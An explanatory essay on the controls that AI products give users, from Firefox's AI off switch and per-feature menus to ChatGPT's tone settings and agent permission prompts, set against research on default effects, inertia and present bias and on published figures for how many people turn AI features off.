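# Off Switches and Graded Controls: What Gives Users Real Control over AI Systems

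## What controls do users of AI systems have?

Many people encounter AI in products they already had, such as a browser that summarises links, a phone that offers to rewrite messages, or a word processor with an assistant in the toolbar. Others seek it out in a chatbot or an *AI agent*, a system that carries out tasks in several steps and acts on files, accounts or other people. Most of these products come with settings, some of which turn the AI off, while others leave it on but change what it does.

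A *user* is a person who uses an AI system but did not build it or configure it for other people. The *provider* is the company that runs the system and decides which controls users get. An *all-or-nothing control* turns a whole system or a whole bundle of features on or off. A *graded control* changes what the system does, or how much it does, while the system keeps running.

Mozilla's web browser, Firefox, has had both an AI off switch and controls for individual AI features since February 2026. Mozilla rushed out the off switch after a backlash against its AI plans. Its chief executive, Enzor-DeMeo (2026), reports in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* that in the following months about 1% of users turned AI off completely and 3% turned off particular features. If so few people use an off switch, does having one give users control over the system, and would finer controls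 give them more?

A user who never touches the off switch may be content, or may be annoyed by the AI every day but have never opened the settings page. The annoyed user needs a *correction*, an act meant to change the system's later behaviour towards what the user wants. Turning everything off is a blunt correction, because the user also loses whatever the AI did well.

### The AI settings page in Firefox

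Firefox's AI controls arrived on desktop computers with version 148, which Mozilla began to release on 24 February 2026. Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox* lists the five features they cover: translation of web pages, written descriptions of images in PDF files, suggested names and tabs for tab groups, previews of a page's key points before the user opens it, and a sidebar for a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. The phone versions have AI controls too. On an iPhone they apply to translations and page summaries, according to iDownloadBlog's *How to turn off AI features in Firefox on iOS and computer*.

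The desktop page has a single switch at the top, labeled "Block AI enhancements". When a user turns it on, the AI features disappear from the browser, along with the pop-ups that advertise them. The switch also blocks any generative AI features Mozilla adds later, and the user's choices survive updates. Users therefore don't have to look for a new setting after every release, which one tester described as the old routine.

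Below the switch, each feature has its own menu with three options, which Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls* defines. "Blocked" hides the feature and deletes any AI model that Firefox had already downloaded for it. "Enabled" means that the user has opted in. "Available" means that the user can see and use the feature. In *Try out AI controls in Firefox (Nightly)*, a discussion thread for people testing an early version, the product manager who posted as stef defined "Available" more narrowly, saying that the feature is visible but nothing runs or downloads until the user explicitly opts in. A tester replied that people would struggle to tell "Available" from "Enabled".

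A user can block everything with the switch, then set translation alone to "Enabled" in its menu, and all other features, present and future, stay blocked. Some testers had expected the switch to grey out the menus beneath it. The product manager replied that the team had left them usable to avoid "forcing an all or nothing decision". One tester still objected that people who want nothing to do with AI will want the extra reassurance that it is completely off, with no loopholes.

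Users will still encounter AI with the switch on. The controls don't cover older machine learning, such as ranking or classification systems, and they don't affect websites or search engines. A Google results page therefore looks the same in Firefox whether the switch is on or off, including any AI-written answers. The switch stops browser extensions from using the AI that Firefox supplies, but they can still call an outside AI service.

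An off switch for AI depends on the provider's definition of AI, which is open to argument. Mozilla listed translation on the page as generative AI, but a tester objected that website translation is older than the AI boom, and Enzor-DeMeo himself describes translation as machine learning.

The menus offer graded control only over the browser as a whole, by letting a user keep some kinds of help and refuse others. For each feature, the user can choose whether to have it but not how it behaves, except that the chatbot menu also lets them pick which company provides the chatbot. Someone who likes link previews but finds the key points too vague has no setting on this page to fix that.

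Mozilla has since added a more deeply integrated kind of AI to Firefox. Mozilla's *Choose the level of AI integration in your browser with Firefox* (2026) describes Smart Window, a window with an assistant that can work with open tabs and browsing history if the user gives permission. The user can turn an ordinary window into a Smart Window for one project and switch it back afterwards. In September 2026, Smart Window was still an English-language beta for people in the United States and Canada.

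### What the provider leaves open

Firefox is unusual in putting both kinds of control on one page. Apple has one switch for its whole suite of AI features and scattered settings for individual ones, according to *How to Turn Off AI Tools*, a guide from the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports. Samsung puts a separate switch for each tool on a single page. Google has no setting that removes AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results, but users can avoid them by choosing the "Web" tab after each search. Meta provides no way to disable its AI altogether on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and Facebook users can do little more than stop it from summarising comments on their own posts.

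An off switch can also be tedious to use. Morgan's *How to remove AI from your life* (2026), written for the British consumer group Which?, explains that people with a personal Microsoft account can turn off the company's assistant, Copilot, in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, but have to do it in each program on each device. Someone with two computers would have to untick six boxes to turn it off in all three programs.

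At work, an administrator often controls some of the settings. Morgan notes that people who sign in with a work or school account may not see the Copilot option. OpenAI lists six settings that govern an outside app in a managed ChatGPT workspace. Most determine whether the app, or a particular action within it, is available, and only one determines when ChatGPT asks before it acts.

Providers also set limits that users cannot lift. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* covers an agent that clicks and types in a web browser on the user's behalf. Anthropic bars the agent from making purchases, creating accounts or permanently deleting files, whatever permissions the user grants. Such limits may well protect users, but the provider controls them, so a product can have many of them and still give users very little control.

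### The main kinds of control

The table sets out the kinds of control that users commonly had in 2026, with an example of each.

| Kind of control | Example | What the user can express | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-product switch | "Block AI enhancements" in Firefox | No AI features at all | From then on, including for features that come later |
| Per-feature switch | The Firefox menus; Samsung's switches for each tool | This feature, but not that one | From then on |
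| Feedback button | "Not interested" on YouTube | Not this video, or not this channel | On later recommendations, if the provider uses the feedback |
| Slider or style setting | "Warmth" in ChatGPT | More or less of a quality that the provider has listed | In the current chat and in new ones |
| Written instruction | Custom instructions in ChatGPT | Anything the user can put into words, up to a length limit | On later replies, in all chats |
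| Permission prompt | Claude in Chrome | Yes or no to an action, or to a whole website | Before the action |
| Stop button | Mistral's agent, Work | Stop | In the middle of a task |

A feedback button takes little effort to use, since the user only has to react to what is on the screen, but the user learns very little about what the reaction will do. On YouTube, a viewer can mark a video "Not interested" and add a reason, such as having already watched it, or ask YouTube to stop recommending a channel. YouTube's *Manage your recommendations & search results* says only that this feedback "may be used to tune your recommendations".

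Style settings make it clearer what will change, but users can adjust only the traits the provider has chosen. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reported that OpenAI added settings for warmth and enthusiasm in December 2025, when some users were complaining about the tone of its latest model. Each can be set to More, Default or Less, and there are similar settings for emoji and for headers and lists. According to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, less warmth should not change an answer's length or completeness, so the company intends the setting to affect only tone.

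A graded control can lack an option to turn something off completely. In November 2025, TikTok announced a test of a setting for how much AI-generated video appears in a person's feed. TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) states that the setting should tailor the feed "rather than removing or replacing content in feeds entirely". Users can therefore ask for less AI-generated video with this setting, but they can't ask for none.

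Written instructions let users express more than any other control. ChatGPT's custom instructions are free text, up to 1,500 characters on the free plan and 5,000 on most paid ones, and they stay in effect until the user edits them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* is unclear about when an edit takes effect. According to one passage, changes apply immediately to all chats, including existing ones, but according to another they show up "only in future conversations". The second passage may mean only that old replies stay unchanged. A user who edits an instruction halfway through a long chat would have to test whether the edit applies there.

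Permission prompts, which appear before an action, and stop buttons are found mostly in agents, where a mistake may already have affected a file or another person by the time the user notices it. Claude in Chrome has three modes that give users graded control over how often they are asked for approval. In the first, it asks the user to approve its actions. In the second, it works on its own while an automatic safety check reviews each action, blocks those it rates unsafe, and sometimes leaves the decision to the user. In the third, it skips approvals altogether. The second mode is the default in the newer version of the side panel where people give Claude its tasks.

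A stop button lets users intervene after an AI agent has started working. Work, an agent from the French AI company Mistral, starts on a task immediately, without a plan for the user to approve, and displays a running checklist of its steps. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* explains that if the agent heads in the wrong direction, the user can press a black square to stop it and then type a new message. The button only stops the agent, so the user has to explain what was wrong in the message.

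How much control a user has depends on the role the product gives them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the features of deployed agents, uses a five-level scale of these roles from Feng and colleagues. At the first level, the user operates the system and the agent helps on request. At the second the user is a collaborator, at the third a consultant, and at the fourth an approver whom the agent contacts only when it is blocked. At the fifth, the user is an observer with no means of involvement.

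### Defaults and the way a choice looks

Each of the standing settings has a *default*, which applies if the user does nothing. A feature is *opt-out* if it is on until the user turns it off, and *opt-in* if it is off until the user turns it on. Apple's recent system updates turned its AI features on, which made them opt-out. The use of people's conversations for training is often opt-out too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, points out in *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) that many AI tools collect data by default on how people use them. Microsoft's Recall, which saves snapshots of activity on a Windows computer, is opt-in. Morgan adds that users can easily agree to Recall during set-up without realising what it does, so an opt-in does not guarantee that the user made a considered decision.

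In Firefox, the switch that blocks AI features is off by default, and the features start as "Available". According to the product manager, they are opt-in because none of them runs until the user agrees. But their buttons and pop-ups are opt-out, since they appear unless the user blocks the features. Several testers wanted Mozilla to block all the features by default and let interested people turn them on.

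Others proposed that Firefox show each user the question when they first install the browser. This is an *active choice*, a design with no default in which the user must pick an option to continue. It saves people from searching for a settings page, but it interrupts everyone, including those who do not care.

*Choice architecture* is the way a designer presents options, including their number, order, wording, timing and default. One tester complained that Firefox answered an attempt to block AI with a confirmation window, which the tester called a "scare screen" and classed as a dark pattern, meaning a design that steers people away from what they came to do. Another disliked the word "Blocked" because it seemed to cast either the AI as malicious or the user as an obstacle, and suggested "Disabled" instead. Removing the window or changing the word would not have given users more options.

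The same tester noticed that the master switch also sets the default for new AI features. Each feature that Mozilla releases automatically starts as "Available" while the switch is off and as "Blocked" once the user has turned it on.

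## Why do people keep a default they dislike?

Users show *inertia* when they keep a setting they dislike although another would suit them better. Economists and psychologists have studied it mostly in pensions, insurance and organ donation, where they can compare what people do under different defaults.

The research gives good support to the claim that defaults change what many people end up with. The *default effect* is the rise in an option's share of choices when it becomes the default. Even a large default effect doesn't prove that people keep defaults they dislike, because the extra share can come from people who don't care either way.

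### How far a default moves choices

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, that compared opt-out and opt-in versions of the same choice. On average, people chose an option more often when it was preselected (d = 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83).

The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals differ. For yes-or-no choices, researchers can calculate it from the two groups' percentages with the formula

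d = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

where p₁ is the share who end up with the option under opt-out and p₂ the share under opt-in. A d of 0.68 could mean a rise from 33% to 67%. If only 5% of people would opt in, it would mean a rise to about 29%.

In the 38 datasets with yes-or-no choices, the average rise was 27 percentage points. Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, which members of the same team wrote for a general audience, says people chose the preselected option "27 percent more often". That understates the result, because a rise of 27 points takes an option from 40% to 67%, while a rise of 27 percent would take it only to 51%.

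The effects varied widely. The default had a clear positive effect in 46 of the 58 datasets, no clear effect in ten, and backfired in two. Chance differences between samples account for only about 2% of the variation. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021) describe a default that backfired in research on whether parents would have their sons vaccinated against HPV. When parents had to opt in, 75% accepted the vaccine, but when they had to opt out, only 52% did.

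The average itself may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Much of the debate concerns *nudges* in general, which are changes to how a choice is set up that steer people without removing any options. Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled 447 effects of nudges and found an average d of 0.43. When Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected the same data for this bias, the average fell to 0.04. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, and they judged the evidence inconclusive on whether that group had any average effect. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the group's average was 0.23 and the evidence leaned weakly towards an effect. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, synthesised 14 meta-analyses and similarly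 found that the average effect of nudges was indistinguishable from zero after correction.

Critics of these corrections object to the averaging. In *Meaningless Means #1*, a post on the statistics blog Data Colada, Joe, Leif and Uri (2022) point out that the 447 effects include a cafeteria study in which people ate more pasta when the staff served bigger portions. We can learn little about any one effect from an average of such different ones. The critics add that researchers may not bother to run or publish studies of defaults, because everyone already expects a large effect.

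Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) raises a more technical problem. The correction methods assume that true effects lie symmetrically around their average, so if that average is near zero, nudges must backfire almost as often as they work. Yet 91% of the reported estimates are positive. Researchers may have hidden the failures, or nudges may seldom backfire, and the data alone aren't enough to tell which. A method that uses only the positive results and doesn't assume symmetry gives a corrected average of 0.37, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60.

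Jachimowicz and colleagues ran their own check on the default studies and found signs that, if anything, large effects were missing. They advise caution about this result because the check is unreliable when effects vary as much as they do here.

A designer who expects an effect of 0.68 from a particular default is therefore likely to be wrong, but some defaults clearly have very large effects. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2002), in *Defined Contribution Pensions*, used the records of three large American companies that began to enrol new employees automatically in a 401(k), a workplace pension into which employees pay part of their salary. After six months, 26% to 43% of people hired under the old opt-in rule had joined, compared with 86% to 96% under the opt-out rule. After three years the gap was still more than 30 percentage points.

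### Effort, endorsement and the reference point

Jachimowicz and colleagues tested three explanations for the default effect:

- *Ease*: staying with the default takes less effort than changing it.
- *Endorsement*: people take the default as advice from whoever set it.
- *Endowment*: people treat the default as what they already have, and judge the alternatives by what they would lose.

Two trained raters scored how strongly each explanation was likely to apply in each study. Defaults had larger effects in studies that they scored higher for endorsement or endowment, but their scores for ease were unrelated to the size of the effect.

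That is limited evidence against the idea that effort keeps people where they are, because the raters judged from descriptions of the studies, and few of the studies varied how hard it was to opt out. Providers and governments vary it a good deal. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement. Other research suggests that such obstacles matter. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* found that making an option less convenient had an average effect of d = 0.67, about as large as the 0.58 for defaults, although the first figure comes from only five observations and the second from 14.

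The three explanations don't apply equally to a user who dislikes the default. Endorsement should have little effect on someone who already thinks the provider chose wrongly. Jachimowicz and colleagues also cite a study which found that defaults work less well when people distrust whoever set them. Endowment may still keep a user from turning off an AI feature they dislike if they worry about losing something useful with it. Effort applies no matter how much the user dislikes the setting.

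Defaults may also have less effect on people with strong preferences. Jachimowicz and colleagues suggest this as a reason why defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases than on environmental choices, though they had no data on how strongly people felt. If they are right, much of the average default effect comes from people who don't mind much, so we can't use it to estimate how many people keep a default they dislike.

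An experiment on organ donation comes closer to the question, because it included an active choice. As White and colleagues recount, Johnson and Goldstein asked people in 2003 to imagine that they had moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be donors. When they had to choose, 79% said yes. When donation was the default, 82% stayed with it, but when the default was not to donate, only 42% signed up. The opt-in rule therefore left many people as non-donors, although most people chose to donate when they had to decide. But the question was hypothetical, so nobody had to live with the result, and people answered it only once.

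### Employees who said they saved too little

To find out whether people keep a setting they dislike, researchers need to ask them how they feel about it and then see what those same people do. Choi and colleagues did this in January 2001 at an American food company with about 10,000 employees. They sent a survey to 590 employees, received 195 usable responses, and matched these to the company's pension records.

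On average, the employees thought they should be saving 13.9% of their income for retirement. About two-thirds said they were saving too little, and only one person said too much. The records were consistent with these answers, with those who said "too low" contributing an average of 5.8% of their income to the plan, compared with 9.0% for those who said "about right".

Of every 100 respondents, 68 said they saved too little, and 24 of those planned to pay in more within the next few months. Only 3 of the 24 did so in the four months after the survey. Most of the 24 had said they would act within one or two months, so four months should have been long enough.

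The sample was small, with 195 people, so 3% is about six of them. Choi and colleagues also warn that it's unclear what people meant by saving "too little" or by intending to save more, and some may have given the answer that sounded responsible. The setting they kept was their current contribution rate, which some had presumably picked themselves, so the survey is evidence of inertia in general, not only of inertia about defaults.

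The same pattern appeared at an insurance company that offered its staff one-hour seminars on personal finance in 2000. Virtually all the attendees who weren't yet in the pension plan said afterwards that they would join, but by the end of June only 14% had. Among employees who hadn't attended, 7% joined over the same period. Of the attendees already in the plan, 28% intended to raise their contributions and 8% did. The researchers had only totals from the evaluation forms, so they couldn't compare what each person intended with what they did. They noticed that people tended to make changes almost immediately or not at all.

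Health insurance offers a larger and more costly example, though without a measure of how people felt. In LSE's *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014), the economist Benjamin Handel summarises his study of employees choosing among their employer's health plans. He compared two groups of about 1,500 employees with almost identical demographics. One group joined the year premiums rose and had to choose a plan at the new prices. The other had joined a year earlier, and many of them already had comprehensive cover, which was now their default. The newcomers were much less likely to choose comprehensive cover.

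Using a model that also allowed for people's health and their attitude to risk, Handel estimated that inertia cost employees an average of $2,032 a year. This shows that people can stay with a poor option even when it costs them a lot of money. But many of these employees may not have known that another plan would suit them better, in which case they had no reason to be dissatisfied. The survey of 195 employees is much smaller, but it gives more direct evidence that people stay even when they say they want to move.

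### Why "I'll do it tomorrow" can last for ever

Procrastination would explain why the employees kept planning to act and didn't. A simple model shows how a small delay can repeat itself indefinitely.

Suppose that changing a setting takes effort c on the day the user does it and brings a benefit b every day after. The user cares less about anything that happens after today, and multiplies its value by a number β between 0 and 1. Economists call this *present bias*. Suppose also that the user believes they will change the setting tomorrow if they don't do it today.

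The user then compares acting today with acting tomorrow. If they act today, they bear the full cost c now, whereas tomorrow's cost feels like only βc. Acting today therefore feels more expensive by c(1 − β). In return, the user gets one extra day of benefit, which feels worth βb. Every later day is the same in both cases and drops out of the comparison. The user acts today only if

βb > c(1 − β)

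Suppose a setting takes five minutes to find and change, and changing it would save the user six seconds (0.1 minutes) every day. Let β be 0.7. Changing it today instead of tomorrow gains one extra day's saving, which feels worth 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 minutes, but makes the task feel 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 minutes longer. The user therefore waits, and because the numbers are the same every day, never changes the setting.

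Changing the setting would have taken five minutes and saved 36.5 over a year. The user would agree that it was worth doing. If they had to choose between changing it today and never changing it, they would change it at once, because the year's benefit multiplied by 0.7 is still about 25.6 minutes. They put it off because they wrongly believe they will do it tomorrow.

White and colleagues quote the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin, who argued about retirement in 1998 that people procrastinate unless even a short delay is bad enough to outweigh the wish to leave the effort for later. In the example, each day's delay feels like losing 0.07 minutes, so it takes about 21 days to add up to 1.5 minutes. Being able to change the setting at any time can make it easier to put off. If the user could change it only once every 30 days, they would do it at the first opportunity.

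A provider can also make the default quicker to change. With the same benefit and the same β, the user stops procrastinating once the change takes less than about 14 seconds. Cutting the time from five minutes to two would make no difference in this model, since the user would still put it off every day.

The model fits the food company's employees, who planned to act within weeks but didn't. It also fits the seminar attendees, who acted straight away or not at all. But people may also forget or change their minds, and some stay because moving isn't worth the trouble yet. The economist Choukhmane built a detailed model of pension saving and found that a cost of $250 for each change, combined with ordinary features of the job market, could explain much of the inertia in 401(k) plans. For example, new employees often leave before they have a full right to the employer's contributions, so they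 lose little by waiting to join.

This kind of explanation fits employees who have looked at their pension and decided to leave it for now. It is less convincing for those who say they will raise their contributions next month and then don't, because someone who had decided the change wasn't worth making wouldn't have planned to make it. How strongly the survey counts against the explanation depends on how serious the employees were about their plans.

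### Defaults that most people left

People don't always stay with a default. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, re-examined American pensions using longer records and found that many employees left a default when it began to take more of their pay.

Some employers raise each employee's contribution rate automatically every year unless the employee opts out. An earlier study estimated that about 85% of employees accepted this default, but it mostly counted people who hadn't opted out before the first increase was due. Choi and colleagues checked whether contributions rose, and found that at 21 firms only 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. In a larger set of plans run by the investment company Vanguard, about 60% accepted.

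Even previously passive savers opted out. In OregonSaves, a state pension scheme, only 47% of them accepted the first automatic increase in their contributions.

Choi and colleagues also found that automatic enrolment raises long-term saving much less than early studies suggested. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after nine firms introduced automatic policies with 55,937 hired in the year before. Using the early studies' approach, they estimated that the policies raised saving by an average of 2.6% of income. When they allowed for what happened later, the estimate fell to 0.6%.

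Part of the difference comes from people changing jobs, losing employer contributions and cashing out their pensions, which has little to do with whether people stick with defaults. Another part comes from employees who started under the opt-in rule and gradually caught up. In a separate sample of 46 plans, Choukhmane estimated that automatic enrolment stopped adding to employees' total contributions after their first year in the job. Many people who seem stuck with a default are just slow to leave it, so they look stuck in a study that ends after six months.

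Choi and colleagues suggest that acceptance was lower at the firms they studied because employees there were more aware of the date of each increase. That date works like the deadline in the procrastination model, because an employee who waits past it sees their take-home pay fall. Present bias keeps people in a default when leaving takes effort now and brings benefits later. But an automatic increase takes money now and pays off in retirement, so present bias also gives an employee a reason to opt out.

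The time people take over a single decision also affects how much a default influences them. White and colleagues ran experiments in which people decided whether to give a small bonus to charity or another good cause. In the first, they recorded how long each of 122 online workers took to decide whether to donate an extra ten cents they had earned. In later experiments they limited the time, in some cases to two seconds. Across the experiments, defaults had a clear effect on people who decided quickly and little or none on people who took longer. Two earlier studies by other researchers had found that time made no difference, but even the quick deciders in those studies took about 20 seconds or more. The donation experiments involved tiny sums, so they show how people treat a choice that barely matters to them.

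### From pensions to software settings

The percentages in these studies don't carry over to software, so there is no reason to expect 43% of people to accept an AI feature because 43% accepted a higher pension contribution. A pension contribution affects someone's pay and their old age, while many AI settings affect a few seconds of attention each day. The pension studies also involve employers, tax rules and years of records.

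The procrastination model applies better here, because it depends on the effort of a change compared with its daily benefit, and both can be small. A user who finds an AI button slightly annoying gains little on any one day by removing it. If they also have to search for the setting, as people do with Copilot in each Office program on each device, the model predicts that many will keep putting it off. People should be much less likely to put off using an off button that sits beside the annoying feature and works in two seconds.

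Updates that undo users' choices give people another reason to keep a default they dislike. In the example above, the five minutes of effort are worth it only if the new setting lasts at least 71 days, even when the choice is between acting now and never acting. A user who expects an update to restore the old setting sooner than that has good reason not to change it. Mozilla's promise that choices in Firefox will survive updates therefore affects whether people use the controls at all, as well as how long their choices last.

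Strength of feeling probably matters in software as well. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite search engines as something most people don't care about deeply, which helps explain why Google has paid billions of dollars to be the default in other companies' browsers. Many users may care just as little about an AI summary or a rewriting tool. Others object strongly to any AI in a product, and they are the most likely to search through the settings. A provider that hears only from them, or looks only at what they switch off, will miss the users who are mildly annoyed every day.

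The findings on decision time apply best to set-up screens and pop-ups, which people often dismiss in a second or two to get on with something else. Many users are likely to accept the default on such a screen with little thought. The findings are harder to apply to a setting buried in a menu, because users who have never opened the menu haven't made even a quick decision about the setting.

A provider also can't assume that users are satisfied with a setting because they leave it unchanged. The food company would have seen very little of its employees' dissatisfaction from the contribution records alone. Similarly, the low share of Firefox users who turned AI off doesn't prove that the rest are satisfied with it.

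## How many people switch AI off when they can?

Providers seldom publish how many people turn their AI features off. Large platforms in the European Union must offer a version of their personalised feeds that doesn't use a profile of the user, but they rarely reveal how many people choose it either. The Firefox figures are therefore unusual, and journalists have inferred a lot from them.

### Firefox's 1% and 3%

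Mozilla's chief executive first gave the figures in an interview with the technology site CNET. The Next Web's *Firefox’s AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it* repeats them and reports that Firefox has around 200 million monthly users. If the percentages apply to all of those users, about 2 million people blocked every AI feature and another 6 million blocked some. The 1% covers both phones and desktop computers, according to PiunikaWeb, which also reported the interview.

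These are shares of all users, including those who have never opened the AI controls page. If only 5% of users had opened it, four out of five of them would have turned something off, but if half had opened it, the share would be only about one in twelve. Enzor-DeMeo doesn't say how many people opened the page, so we can't tell from these figures how popular the controls are with people who know about them.

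The counts may also be a little low. Mozilla's *Add granular telemetry for AI Controls preference changes* (2026), an entry in the company's public list of software changes, shows that Firefox 148 recorded use of the main switch but not changes to the menu for each feature. Mozilla began recording those changes in version 149, so the 3% may leave out some choices that people made in the first weeks. The counts also leave out people who turned off Firefox's usage reporting, who are probably keener than most to block AI.

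Another figure from Mozilla makes the 1% look less like an endorsement of AI. Fast Company Middle East's *Firefox wants to be the anti-Chrome browser for the AI era* quotes Firefox head Ajit Varma as saying that just 5% of users have tried the chatbot sidebar, the browser's most prominent AI feature. About as many have turned off some AI. If the two percentages describe the same group of users, at least 91% have done neither.

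Enzor-DeMeo warns against concluding that people love AI. He adds that users were more likely to turn off features that felt close to generative AI, and that most people found translation useful. This is consistent with three times as many people turning off particular features as blocking everything. When users can turn off individual features, many who object to some of them seem to prefer that to blocking them all.

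The Next Web goes further, concluding that most people who said they wanted a switch either didn't follow through or found some features worth keeping. But nobody counted how many people asked for one, and two million users could easily include everyone who complained.

### Votes and visits at DuckDuckGo

A poll by DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, seems to suggest the opposite. In January 2026, the company asked the public to vote "Yes AI" or "No AI". TechSpot reports that 90% of more than 175,000 participants voted no.

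Anyone on the web could vote, and DuckDuckGo had no practical way to separate its own users from other people. The earliest voters were especially unlikely to be typical. Before the official launch, employees had hidden a link to the vote on DuckDuckGo's separate No AI page, a version of its search engine with the AI features turned off. According to an episode of the company's podcast, *Duck Tales*, someone found the link and shared it on the social network Bluesky. Almost 50,000 votes came in before the company promoted the poll.

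By 21 January the poll had more than 85,000 votes, about 93% of them against AI. The final result was 90% against, so roughly 87% of the later votes must have been against it. Opposition fell only slightly as the poll reached more people, but the later voters had also chosen to take part, and people with strong feelings are more likely to vote.

The poll and the Firefox figures are easier to reconcile as numbers of people than as percentages. Ninety percent of the poll's 175,000 votes is about 158,000. Firefox's 1% is around 2 million people, more than twelve times as many. A small minority of a large population can supply all of those votes, so the poll doesn't show that most people want AI out of their search engine.

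The question was also all-or-nothing. Mary McGee, who helped run the campaign, acknowledges in the podcast that people are sometimes "yes for some things and no for other things". DuckDuckGo's experience with its own features supports this. Its communications chief told Tom's Guide, in *Google is force-feeding AI with no way to opt*, that two of its most popular search features in years were a filter that removes AI-made images and Search Assist, which writes AI answers at the top of the results.

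Search Assist appears on roughly a quarter of searches, and users can have it appear often, sometimes, only when they ask, or never. In another episode of DuckDuckGo's podcast *Duck Tales* (2026), a product manager describes it as one of the highest-rated parts of the search engine. But she says the company has very little information about how people interact with its results, so it relies on those who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down or leave a comment. Like the voters, these people chose to respond. The two groups gave nearly opposite impressions of AI in search, and we can't infer from either what users who didn't respond think.

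Visits to the No AI page are better evidence in one respect, because people had to change where they searched. On 19 May 2026, Google announced a redesign that put AI at the centre of its search box. From 20 to 25 May, visits to the No AI page were on average 22.7% higher than a week earlier, according to Tom's Guide. MacRumors' *DuckDuckGo's 'No AI' Search Traffic Climbs as Users Reject Google's AI Overhaul* (2026) reports that visits later reached three times their usual level, on 28 May, and had averaged about 84% above usual since the announcement.

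DuckDuckGo supplied these numbers and had an obvious interest in publicising them. Still, there is some reason to believe that Google's announcement caused the rise. The announcement was aimed mainly at Americans, and DuckDuckGo said that its growth in the United States was several times its growth elsewhere.

The reports give no base figure. DuckDuckGo gave only percentages, so use of its No AI page could have tripled and still be small. The closest substitute is DuckDuckGo's share of the American search market, which EMARKETER's *DuckDuckGo rides anti-AI backlash as Google Search shifts toward genAI* gives as 1.74% in April 2026. If a tenth of DuckDuckGo's American searches went through the No AI page before the announcement, which is only a guess, the page would have handled about 0.17% of all American searches then and about 0.5% at three times that level.

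We also can't tell from the rise in visits how many people went to the trouble of avoiding AI, only that some did. DuckDuckGo was promoting browser extensions that make No AI search the default, and one person who installs an extension may add dozens of visits a day.

### Which ChatGPT model people use

ChatGPT shows more clearly what happens when a provider changes a default. Its users are choosing between two kinds of AI here, so the figures don't measure how many people reject AI. But they do show that the use of an optional setting can be a poor measure of what people would accept.

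A *reasoning model* works through a problem before it answers, so it takes longer than an ordinary model but usually does better on hard questions. Until August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted one had to select it. OpenAI then released GPT-5 with a *router*, software that sends each question to either a fast model or a reasoning model.

A few days after the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the share of free users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, from 7% to 24%. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes these figures and takes them to show how few people had used the old menu to move off the standard model.

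The Plus figures are more striking because these users were paying for access to better models, yet 93% of them didn't use a reasoning model on a typical day. Many had no hard question to ask that day. But the share using one more than tripled within days of the router's arrival, too fast for many people to have acquired new kinds of problems. Judging only by what people had chosen from the menu before then would have underestimated how often a reasoning model might help.

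The higher figures don't measure preference either, because the router had made the choice for most of the additional users, some of whom may have disliked the wait. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that on 11 December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheaper plan. After that, they got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected "Thinking" from a menu. Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default* quotes OpenAI as saying it made the change "to maximise choice".

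OpenAI likely had other motives. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a summary of reporting by the magazine WIRED, attributes the change to a fall in daily ChatGPT users, because people preferred quick answers to better ones. Reasoning models also cost more to run, and free users don't pay for them. Subscribers to Plus and the more expensive Pro plan kept the router. The fast default lasted into 2026. In May of that year, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), OpenAI began moving all users to a newer version, GPT-5.5 Instant.

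Free users could still ask for reasoning after December, so in principle they had as many options as before. The August evidence suggests that far fewer of them would ask for it. If OpenAI later found that only 1% or 2% selected "Thinking", it would be repeating the earlier mistake if it concluded that the rest had considered the option and rejected it.

The second ChatGPT figure is for GPT-4o, an older model that many people liked for its warmth. OpenAI withdrew it when GPT-5 came out, then restored it after some Plus and Pro subscribers complained. In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model for good in February, and gave as one reason that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

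That percentage understates demand because most ChatGPT users are on the free plan and couldn't choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty had a plan that included it, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option. Counting by the day lowers the figure further, because someone who used GPT-4o once a week would be counted on only one day in seven.

OpenAI's broader point may still be right. Most people had moved to GPT-5.2, and the company had added tone settings that could replace some of what they missed. But the share of daily users who make a choice doesn't measure how much it matters to them, and the complaints in August had come from a small group who cared a great deal.

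### When the off switch removes too much

Gmail users have less freedom than Firefox users to refuse one AI feature and keep the rest. Google puts Gemini, its AI assistant, and older features under a single "smart features" setting. Turning it off to get rid of Gemini's summaries also removes suggested replies and the automatic sorting of mail into tabs such as Promotions and Social.

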